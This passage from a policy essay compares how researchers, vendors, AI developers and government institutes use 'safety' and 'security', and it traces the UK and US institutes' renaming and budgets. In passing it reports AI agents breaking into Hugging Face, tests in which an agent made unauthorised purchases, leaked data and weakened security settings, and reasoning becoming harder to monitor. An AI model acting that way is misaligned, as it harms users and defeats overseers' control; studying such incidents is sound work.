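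Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms, such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how serious it would be, though not every study included all three questions.

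The table gives the average change in ratings caused by the headlines about existential risk. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating (scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
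| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about AI's power to cause a catastrophe, though this effect was not significant on the ten-point scale in Study 3. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings in the other three rows should have fallen, but only one did. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated immediate harms 0.42 points less serious, and the adjusted result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

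That drop is the experiments' best evidence for distraction, but it did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and had each one rate more statements. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect in Study 3 between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but one as large as in Study 2 is unlikely. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

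*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her experiments measured how people felt just after reading five headlines, and years of such headlines might affect them differently.

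### From opinions to research budgets

Participants in the experiments could rate both kinds of risk highly, because worrying about one did not reduce their worry about the other. But a foundation with $10 million to spend might spend less on bias to pay for a new programme on extinction, even if it believes bias is as serious as ever.

The people who make such decisions are also unrepresentative of the public. A few foundation directors, officials and company executives control much of the money, and they may spend years listening to the same advisers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction, accepting that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction among individuals but treating the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential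 plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

Measuring distraction in research budgets requires an estimate of what funders would have done if they had never taken up existential risk. A rise in grants for AI ethics would not rule out distraction, because interest in all areas of AI grew after ChatGPT. A better test would compare funders who took up existential risk with similar funders who did not, before and after the first group took it up. If ethics grants grew by 20 percent in the first group and by 60 percent in the second, that would be evidence of distraction, even though neither group had cut its ethics grants.

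## How companies use the word

A hospital manager choosing a chatbot is more likely to read vendors' web pages and a developer's system card than a paper by a philosopher. The vendors' pages show how the industry uses the word "safety", though they are not an authority on its meaning because vendors write them to sell products. Several vendors define safety and security separately but then list security measures under safety.

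### Cisco's framework

AI security researchers at Cisco, which makes networking and security equipment, have written a framework that customers can use to find and rank the risks of their AI systems. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define "AI security" and "AI safety" inconsistently. They define security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity, and safety as helping to ensure that AI systems behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values".

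This definition of safety covers alignment and much of AI ethics. It omits harm, which is central to the engineers' definition, and includes reliability, which engineers keep apart from safety. Chang and colleagues also split the three concepts in the name of the ethics conference FAccT, placing fairness and transparency under safety and accountability under security. They treat accountability as part of security because people now lend AI agents their own permissions and need to be able to audit and control how the agents use them.

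When Chang and colleagues describe safety in detail, they bring back harm and leave out much of the definition. They list 25 types of harmful content in five groups. The largest group, "Safety Harms and Toxicity", has 16 types, including weapons, self-harm, hate speech, animal abuse and profanity. The other nine types cover hacking, false information and unauthorised professional advice, intellectual property, and privacy.

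Discrimination is not one of the 25 types. A triage tool that misses women's heart attacks fails the definition, which requires fairness, but the list doesn't cover it because sending a patient to the back of a queue is not offensive content. The list does cover a chatbot that invents a drug dose, under "Hallucinations / Misinformation". But that type belongs to a group called "Integrity Compromise", which Chang and colleagues contrast with the group for direct physical or psychological harm. A false dose that could kill someone is therefore not classed as a "safety harm", although profanity is. "Integrity" also means something different here than in the definition of security, where it concerns tampering, since a model can invent a dose without anyone having tampered with it.

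Chang and colleagues have a good reason to cover both subjects in one framework. An attacker might use a prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal training data at the same time, or use a jailbreak to make a model write hate speech. They recommend testing whether each method of attack can produce each type of harmful content, which a company could not do if its security and content teams worked separately. This justifies testing the two together, but not giving them one name. Yet Chang and colleagues shorten the framework's name to "AI Security Framework", and say they use the short and full names interchangeably.

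### IBM and two glossaries

IBM's web page *What is AI safety?* also separates safety from security. Safety deals with "inherent issues and unintended consequences", and security protects AI systems from external threats such as cyberattacks and data breaches. But the page lists cybersecurity among the six types of risk that call for safety measures, along with bias, privacy, loss of control, existential risk and malicious misuse. The safety measures it lists include "ethical AI frameworks" and "security protocols" such as encryption and access control.

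IBM could defend the second list, because security is often a precondition for safety. The list of risks is harder to reconcile with the definitions. IBM assigns external threats, such as break-ins, to security. Malicious misuse, such as the fraudulent invoice letters, fits neither definition.

Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, combines the risk and intent senses in its glossary. Its *AI Safety* says that safe systems "operate as intended without causing unintended harm". That definition leaves out deliberate harm, yet the glossary's seven areas of safety include preventing intentional misuse. They also include fairness and privacy, although the company says that safety is not the same as ethics. It describes ethics as a broader philosophical framework and safety as a set of practical measures. On that view, asking what fairness requires is ethics, while comparing a tool's error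 rates for men and women is safety work.

NordVPN sells a service that encrypts internet traffic. Its short glossary entry *AI safety* lists hacking as a safety concern alongside accidents, misalignment and existential risk. The entry does not define security, so it cannot contradict itself as IBM's page does, but it also does not help readers tell a hacked model from a faulty one.

The companies disagree least about unfair treatment:

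| | Unfair treatment | Attack on a model | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chang and colleagues (Cisco)** | Safety by definition, but not one of the 25 content types | Security | Safety, as harmful content |
| **IBM** | Safety | Security by definition, but also on the list of safety risks | On the list of safety risks, but outside both definitions |
| **Credo AI** | Safety | Security by definition, but safety includes robustness under adversarial conditions | Safety, but outside the definition if the harm is intended |
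| **NordVPN** | Safety | Safety | Not listed |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, runs an AI Safety Initiative, which IBM describes as a coalition that helps organisations use AI that is "safe, responsible and ethical". According to Pivot Point Security (2026), a firm that advises companies on security, the initiative has so far concentrated on security and governance and will cover AI safety later. Pivot Point uses "AI safety" to mean failures without an attacker, such as bias, invented facts and agents that exceed their instructions. The initiative's name makes more sense if the alliance uses "safety" more broadly, as a general term that includes security.

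### What two developers file under safety

Developers of the most capable models publish much more detail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists the seven most important things to know about the safety of that launch. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, covers many of the same topics. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses "safety evaluations" for tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, agents and alignment.

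Many of these items could go in more than one category, so sorting them requires a rule. In the table below, each item goes in the first category whose question gets the answer yes:

1. **Attack:** Is somebody manipulating, breaking into or copying the model without permission?
2. **Misuse:** Is somebody using the model to do deliberate harm?
3. **Intent:** Is the model departing from what its developer or user authorised, or misreporting its work?
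4. **Accident:** Could someone suffer an injury or loss that nobody intended?
5. **Ethics:** Is somebody being treated unfairly or losing a right?
6. **Content policy:** Does the answer break the developer's rules about what the model may say or do?

A question mark means that the item fits its category only loosely or fits another almost as well.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 |
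|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Resisting jailbreaks; resisting prompt injection; encrypting saved copies of the model | Resisting jailbreaks; resisting prompt injection; preventing others from copying the model's abilities (?) |
| **Misuse** | Skill at finding and exploiting security flaws (?); requests for help with violence or fraud | Skills useful for chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack skills (?); malicious requests to agents; covert influence campaigns |
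| **Intent** | Staying within authorised scope; monitoring for misalignment; evading monitors; data loss and unauthorised purchases (?) | Results of a broad alignment audit; acting outside set boundaries; actions that are hard to reverse (?) |
| **Accident** | Stricter limits for users under 18 (?) | User wellbeing and mental health (?) |
| **Ethics** | None of the seven items | Bias; even-handedness on political questions (?) |
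| **Content policy** | Safe answers to difficult requests; needless refusals (?) | Harmless answers under the Usage Policy; needless refusals (?) |

The OpenAI column covers all seven items in the overview, some of which contain several topics. The Anthropic column is a selection from the card's executive summary, with additions. The alignment audit, the boundaries and the hard-to-reverse actions come from the "Safety" paragraph of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The protection against copying comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), which lists it with the safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

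Protection against copying may not belong on the list, because the copier may be a paying customer. A customer can send a model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called *distillation*. The developer then loses a commercial advantage, even if nobody is hurt. But the copy may lack the original's safeguards, which would make copying a safety problem even under a narrow definition of safety.

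Cyberattack skills are also hard to classify because a criminal could use them, or an agent could use them without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment".

One of Anthropic's tests fits none of the six categories. The company assesses whether Opus 5.5 could replace its research scientists and engineers, and concludes that the model is far from doing so. A model could have this ability without injuring, cheating or disobeying anyone. Anthropic tests for it because the ability could make later dangers arrive sooner, so the test counts as a safety test only because it gives early warning.

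Accidents in the engineers' sense are the weakest category in the table, with only two entries, both doubtful. This partly depends on the order of the questions. Data loss and hard-to-reverse actions would count as accidents if the question about accidents came before the one about intent, because an agent that deletes the wrong files harms its user whatever she authorised.

Even then, OpenAI's seven items would not cover the nurse who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot, since none of them mentions medical answers or factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both, in separate chapters on health and hallucinations. It describes HealthBench, its main medical benchmark, as a test of health "performance and safety", whereas Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 lists healthcare benchmarks under capabilities. The same kind of mistake can therefore count against a model's safety at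 one company and its ability at another. Developers have some excuse for saying little about such accidents, because the harm depends on the ward, the pharmacist and the pump, but a hospital that reads only the overview would learn more about jailbreaks than about wrong doses.

The lack of an ethics entry for OpenAI is weaker evidence. The overview is a one-page summary, and a company may test for bias without ranking it among the most important facts about a launch. Differences in how much companies publish can also look like differences in what they call safety. The table leaves out Google. Comparing older cards in *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complained that Google gave only a brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro and often withheld the results, while Anthropic published about 150 pages, though it also withheld some results.

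Developers report needless refusals under safety, even though a chatbot that refuses to discuss knives with a cook endangers nobody. They do this because a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so a low rate of harmful answers is more impressive when the model also answers harmless questions.

### One word at three widths

OpenAI uses "safety" in the same document with three meanings, each narrower than the last. In the title of its overview, the word covers all seven items, including attacks. In the item on alignment, OpenAI says that Astra is better at respecting "safety and security boundaries", naming safety separately from security. In the "Model Safety" chapter of the full system card, OpenAI mostly measures how often the model's answers and actions comply with its safety policies, and covers jailbreaks and alignment in other chapters.

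In the narrowest usage, "safe" means roughly "permitted by the developer's policies". Safety in this sense is easy to score because a grader can compare an answer with a rule without estimating who might get hurt. But the score depends on the rules, so if a developer decided to allow graphic violence in fiction, its model could score as safer even if its answers stayed the same.

A single total can also hide different kinds of problem. In OpenAI's alignment chapter, Astra worked through tasks in realistic office software, and graders counted the "misaligned outcomes". These included unauthorised purchases, leaked data, destroyed files and weakened security settings. OpenAI then repeated the test with instructions telling the model when to ask for the user's approval:

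| Share of tests with a bad outcome, GPT-6 Astra | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All misaligned outcomes | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The total fell slightly. Unauthorised transactions became much less common, while the rate of data leaks barely changed. A finance department would care most about the transactions and a security team about the leaks, but neither could work out its own result from the total.

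Anthropic's documents show that a model can improve on one part of safety and do worse on another. Anthropic opens the "Safety" paragraph of its Opus 5.5 announcement by reporting that the model got the best scores of any so far on the company's alignment audit. But in the system card's tests of the model as an agent, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model evaluated. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so they don't show how often a criminal would succeed. A model that does what people ask can do well on following users' intent and badly on preventing misuse for the same reason, and a headline about "safety" can refer to either result.

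### Three patterns of usage

**Full interchange** means that a writer could swap "safety" and "security" without changing what a sentence refers to. The clearest case is Cisco's use of two names for its framework, but it is a modest one, because Chang and colleagues define the two words separately and swap them only in the title. In a looser version, writers treat the pair as a single subject. In *Claude Opus 5 Security & Safety*, written for the AI company NeuralTrust, Alessandro Pignati (2026) estimates that about two-thirds of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 deals with "safety and security". That share includes scaling policy, cyber capabilities, safeguards and alignment, and Pignati does not assign each topic to one word or the other.

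**Separate definitions followed by mixed lists** are easy to detect by checking each item on a company's safety list against the company's own definition. IBM's list includes cybersecurity and Credo AI's includes intentional misuse, though neither item fits the company's definition. Cisco has the opposite problem, because its definition requires fairness but its list has no type for discrimination. This pattern probably causes the most trouble for customers, since the definitions lead them to expect a division of labour that the lists do not follow. If a manager gave IBM's safety list to one team and its description of security to another, both teams would be dealing with break-ins.

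Organizations that deliberately use "safety" as an umbrella term keep the topics under it distinct. OpenAI puts jailbreaks, alignment and protections for teenagers under "safety", but discusses each separately, so readers can find the one they want. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly states which risks it covers. NordVPN's entry also uses "safety" as an umbrella term, but it is too short to show whether the choice was deliberate.

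The same company can follow more than one pattern. In an account of how it prepared Astra for release, OpenAI refers to new "safety and security requirements", which separates the two words, but then describes its defences against cyber abuse as its "overall safety approach". The second phrase treats detecting and disrupting attackers, typically a job for security staff, as part of safety.

These sources don't show how common each pattern is. Chang and colleagues say that usage is inconsistent, and Pivot Point Security says that people often use the two terms interchangeably, but neither gives a count. Counting would require choosing a sample of companies in advance and having two people independently classify each use of the words. The Cisco, IBM and glossary pages are a biased sample, because a company that defines "AI safety" may be more careful with the term than one that only uses it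 in an advertisement.

### Why companies mix the terms

The best-supported explanation is that the same tools deal with several problems. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic has added a *sandbox*, an isolated space in which an agent can work, and a program that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. A sandbox can stop an agent from deleting a customer database whether the agent misread its instructions, obeyed a hidden command in a web page or was working for a thief. The engineers who build the sandbox have little reason to decide whether it is for safety or security. Much the same is true of OpenAI's monitoring and isolation.

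There is less evidence that companies also give safety and security to the same team. Cisco's security researchers wrote its definition of safety, which may be why their detailed list of safety problems resembles a content filter's settings. But Pivot Point Security warns that different teams may be responsible for different AI risks. It quotes Jason Rebholz, head of the security company Evoke Security, who asks which part of a firm should handle an AI incident that is not a cyber incident. He would not need to ask if one team already handled everything. In one of his examples, Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a government report that contained invented research and an invented quotation from a court judgment. There had been no attack, so a security team might reasonably have said that the report was not its responsibility.

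**Customer demand** is a plausible explanation, but the documents are better evidence of what companies want to sell. Cisco compares its framework with those of other organisations on seven features, including "unified integration", and gives itself a full "yes" on all seven. None of the others gets a "yes" for integration. A broad framework helps Cisco stand out, whether or not customers asked for one. Credo AI's glossary contains a leftover drafting note that a passage was "adjusted to fit AI Safety's conceptual nature for TOFU readers". "TOFU" is marketing shorthand for "top of the funnel", meaning people who are only beginning to consider a purchase. The note shows that Credo AI adapted its account of safety from a template to suit possible customers, and a long list of topics gives these readers more reasons to keep reading. The questions that buyers send to suppliers, or interviews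 with the people who answer them, would be better evidence of demand.

Regulation affects what companies build and document. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 includes watermarking designed to comply with the EU's AI Act, and Credo AI says regulators increasingly expect records of safety work. But a company can comply with a law without using "safety" for everything the law covers. Chang and colleagues connect attacks that hijack an AI system's goals to the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. That connection would be a reason to call those attacks a security problem.

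Companies also have a reputation to protect. IBM says that safe AI helps to build consumer trust and guard against legal liability, and "safe" is a more comforting word than "compliant" or "tested". These are reasons to want safe products, but they would also be reasons to stretch the word, though no company admits to choosing it because it sounds good. OpenAI's overview is some evidence that the company doesn't use "safety" only to reassure people. The first item is that Astra has reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and the fifth is that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. A company that only wanted to reassure people would have left both out, although OpenAI also pairs the bad news with claims that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor.

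A simpler explanation is that developers inherited the word from the research community that took the name "AI safety" around 2015. Dario Amodei, the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), now runs Anthropic. This explains why developers use the word better than it explains how broadly they now use it. The paper set security and fairness aside as separate problems, whereas Anthropic's safety documents now cover both prompt injection and bias.

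## Government institutes and research money

The British and American governments each founded an AI safety institute in 2023 and dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. These institutes test AI models and work with outside researchers, so a change in how they define their subject could affect which research gets done. The renaming doesn't prove that research has changed, because a government can rename an institute without changing its work or budget.

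### How a definition decides who gets paid

A foundation that offers £1 million for research on "AI safety" could receive one proposal to find out why a triage tool misses women's heart attacks and another to measure whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a poison.

If the foundation defines safety as protection from deliberate harm, it will reject the triage project before anyone has judged its quality. If the definition includes accidental injuries, both teams are eligible, and the foundation has to choose reviewers. Security specialists can tell whether the poison test is realistic, but they may regard a comparison of error rates as routine statistics. Medical statisticians may undervalue the poison test instead. If the foundation measures success by the number of dangerous abilities a team discovers, the triage team will have nothing to report even if it halves the number of missed heart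 attacks, and it may not get a second grant.

Governments set similar goals for their institutes. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT, then the UK's science and technology department, gave the new body a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. By that measure, an early warning is a success even if no company benefits. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) includes among the renamed US institute's tasks helping to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Success at that task depends on whose standards other countries adopt.

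### The UK institute drops bias

In 2023, DSIT planned four kinds of test for the institute. Researchers would measure what models could do to help criminals or hostile states, such as supplying knowledge of chemical weapons. They would study models' effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy and discrimination. They would check whether a model's safeguards held against determined attackers. They would also look for abilities that could let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. DSIT included "AI safety and security" in the institute's scope.

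On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. It also said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias, though not freedom of speech, had been one of the institute's testing priorities in 2023.

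| Subject | 2023 remit | 2025 remit |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, with more emphasis |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not a focus |
| Privacy and psychological harm | Yes | Absent from the announcement |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not among the named priorities | Yes, with a new team |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, according to Kyle |

Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, writing that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months and that the new name matched what the public expected of such an institute. He said his department would deal with bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination. He also cited the warning in the "International AI Safety Report" that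 danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's work therefore still included the risk of losing control, which many researchers would call a safety problem, although its new name refers only to security.

When he announced the change, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the exclusion of bias, unless the institute had done little work on bias. It had at least prepared to study AI's wider effects on society. In a progress report before the renaming, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, was joining to lead that work.

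In *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI policy, instead attributes the new name to a "broader mandate" covering both safety and security. But DSIT had already included both in 2023, and the government narrowed the remit in 2025 by excluding bias, though it also added work on crime.

As of November 2026, the AI Security Institute's mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". A researcher who read only that sentence could reasonably think that bias was included.

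In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which weakens Kyle's assurance that his own department would look after fairness. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the new departments for AI strategy, online safety and the institute, but does not mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

### The US institute becomes a standards centre

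On 3 June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of NIST, the government's standards agency. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, the original institute aimed to lead American work on AI safety and trust, including tests of advanced models.

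The US Department of Commerce kept those tests and the voluntary agreements with developers that make them possible. It told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI would also compare American models with those of foreign adversaries, look for backdoors in the foreign models, and oppose what it considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

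Lutnick's reasons were almost the opposite of Kyle's. Kyle pointed to growing danger, while Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. But Lutnick also promised that American AI would meet national security standards, so both men made national security central to the new remit.

The word "demonstrable" could have excluded loss of control in 2025, when most of the evidence for it came from theory and controlled tests. Excluding it became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make CAISI permanent, cited this "loss of control" as evidence that CAISI's work was urgent, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

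Observers disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to speed and global competition. Both were partly right. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with leading American ones, as its new remit required. But in July 2026 it was still testing new models much as before, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Paul Christiano, who defined intent alignment, was still there with the title "head of AI safety".

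### NIST rewrites its agreements

In March 2025, about three months before the government renamed the AI Safety Institute, NIST issued a new agreement for outside organisations that work with the institute. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". WIRED reported the changes in an article that also appeared in EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content comes from, which can help people recognise deepfakes.

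Members could still study fairness after the removal of that skill from the list, but those who wanted to study it with NIST could no longer cite the agreement to show that it was part of the job.

NIST also changed the kind of bias it focused on. Earlier agreements had encouraged researchers to find and fix bias related to gender, race, age or wealth, according to the trade magazine B&T. The new wording refers to ideological bias, which is a political or moral slant in a model's answers. A triage tool that misses women's heart attacks has no such slant, so a project on it fits the old wording much better than the new.

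In May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had brought together more than 280 organisations, the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. It also revised the consortium's research scope, according to its notice in the Federal Register. The news site FedScoop traces the change to a recommendation in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for research on measuring AI to "promote the development of AI".

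The new consortium has six working groups, including one on "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations" (ANSI, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov, NIST wants this work to support the use of language models in intelligence analysis. This adds another concern to the term "bias", which is whether a model's biases could mislead an analyst. A researcher who studies bias in hospitals may therefore find that the group isn't interested in her work.

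NIST says that it will accept qualified organisations on a first-come, first-served basis, so no panel will compare good proposals. Selection will depend mostly on the stated scope and required capabilities, so their exact wording matters more than it would in an ordinary grant competition. Existing members don't have to reapply, but they must sign an amendment accepting the changes. The agreements cover joint research and are not grants, so they affect what people study with NIST but don't show where research money went.

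### Security as national security

*National security* protects a country and its people from serious threats, with or without AI. It overlaps with AI security when a foreign state tries to steal a model's weights. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) put this threat at the top of their agenda. Other cases involve only one of the two. A chatbot that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent threatens national security even though nobody has attacked the chatbot. A customer who uses a prompt injection to get a discount from a shop's chatbot breaches AI security without endangering the country.

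The strongest reason for government institutes to concentrate on national security is that they can do tests that others can't. DSIT argued in 2023 that some of these evaluations require such sensitive knowledge that only governments could run them. A university can't check a chatbot's answers against secret information about weapons, for example, though it can compare a tool's error rates for men and women. If a government has only a few dozen good testers, it makes sense to use them on work nobody else could do.

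Governments also make an economic argument. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury argued that Britain would gain from AI only if its infrastructure, businesses and public services could withstand new threats. This argument was more persuasive because two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

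Some critics worried about what the institutes would neglect. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections to the British change. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Chris Sestito, head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, feared that people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship. Lutnick complained of censorship about four months later. Sestito doubted, though, that the new names would change much, because he thought policy had been largely ineffective.

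AI Now (2025), a research institute that studies the power of technology companies, objected to the new focus. It saw the British institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using advanced AI in defence, and warned that these models' cyber vulnerabilities could threaten national security. Kyle described the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess whether AI has scientific skills with both civilian and military uses. Such an assessment can test whether a model could help someone make a weapon without putting the model into weapons.

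AI Now still had grounds to worry about the government's different roles. The press release that announced the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic, partly about using AI in public services. A government that tests a company's models and also hopes to use them has a reason to want good results.

In "Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security" (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West criticise the altered meaning of "safety". That meaning could also mislead an army. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents might do well in tests for dangerous knowledge but still mistake an ambulance for a tank when an army uses it to identify targets. An institute can avoid this confusion by stating exactly which danger it tested for. DSIT took a step in that direction in 2023, when it said the institute would not designate any system as "safe".

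The argument about secret knowledge supports a specialised institute, but it doesn't settle who should pay for research on bias. Kyle's division of labour works only if other public bodies have the money and staff to do that research.

### Did the money change too?

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop, so the US government changed the institute's name and remit but not its budget. Obernolte's bill would provide $20 million a year, though he has said CAISI really needs closer to $100 million. He proposed the larger figure in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need.

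The British institute has much more money. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced another £120 million.

| | Name | Remit | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK institute** | New in February 2025 | Less on bias, more on crime | £240 million in 2025, then another £120 million in 2026 |
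| **US institute** | New in June 2025 | More on standards and foreign models | $10 million a year before and after |
| **NIST's consortium** | New in May 2026 | New wording on skills in 2025 and a new scope in 2026 | Joint research, not grants |

The British figures do not prove that the new name attracted the money. The taskforce that preceded the institute got £100 million in 2023, but that figure and the £240 million may cover different numbers of years. AI models also became much better at cyberattacks over the same period, so the government might have paid for more testing even under the old name. The totals also do not show whether money moved from bias to crime, which would require figures for the institute's spending on each subject before and after February 2025.

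An institute can also lose influence while its budget stays stable. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started in April 2026, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants to change the remit again. FedScoop reported that in 2025 he said NIST should go "back to basics" and produce standards and measurement methods that industry could use for its own evaluations. By July 2026 he was telling Congress that CAISI needed more resources to test and evaluate models. If Congress provides them, the wording of the law will affect whether the money pays for tests of dangerous models, technical standards or comparisons with China.

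### Where three projects could apply

The British government supports AI research through several schemes with different purposes. The table shows which schemes three imaginary projects would fit, judging only by the short description of each scheme given there. The projects are the study of women's missed heart attacks, a study of jailbreaks, and a study of agents that exceed their instructions. A scheme's full rules could exclude projects that its short description would allow.

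| Scheme | Missed heart attacks | Jailbreaks | Disobedient agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Security Institute** (extra £120 million) | Unlikely, since it concerns bias | Yes | Yes |
| **Fairness Innovation Challenge** (as Kyle described it in 2025) | Yes | No | No |
| **Sovereign AI's R&D Procurement Scheme** (extra £60 million) | Possibly, as health care or safe adoption | Yes, as AI security | Possibly, as assurance |
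| **National Cyber Shield challenge fund** (£25 million) | No | Possibly, if it helps cyber defence | Possibly, if it helps cyber defence |
| **AI Challenge Prize** (£15 million) | Possibly, if it leads to a health product | No | No |

The heart attack study has no obvious place at the institute, which received the largest of these sums, but it could still get public money. The researchers would have to present it as fairness research in one application and as health technology in another. They might also have to change the project, because the prize rewards firms and innovators that solve people's health problems. A team that only wanted to measure how often triage tools fail women would probably need to build a better tool.

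The jailbreak study has more funding options because the descriptions of two large schemes include "AI security". But a team that wanted to reduce jailbreaks that merely make a chatbot swear might struggle to get funding from an institute concerned with weapons and crime, because a national security remit favours research on some attacks over others.

### Why spending totals don't match

The total for the package Britain announced in October 2026 depends on what is counted. The trade association techUK, in *Budget Bytes* (2026), counts more than £415 million for "AI security". That sum includes £120 million for the institute, £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for the cyber shield and £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in computer systems.

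The cyber shield will use AI agents to defend other computers, and the new biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, so most of this money is not for making AI models safer. "AI security" here includes using AI for security as well as securing AI itself. An AFP report in The Straits Times describes the same announcement as more funding for "artificial intelligence safety".

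| What someone counts | Total |
|---|---|
| The institute that tests AI models | £120 million |
| All four items that techUK counts as AI security | £415 million |
| Those items plus free use of AI models for the biosecurity laboratory | Up to £615 million |

The last row includes up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the laboratory can spend only on using AI models, not on researchers' salaries. The credits may be useful to its scientists, but providing them may cost the companies less than their stated value.

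Funding announcements also cover different periods. HM Treasury says that extra money for the AI Economics Institute will last three years, but gives no period for the AI Security Institute's £120 million. That institute's annual budget would rise from about £66 million to about £186 million if it got all the money in one year, or to about £106 million if the money were spread over three years.

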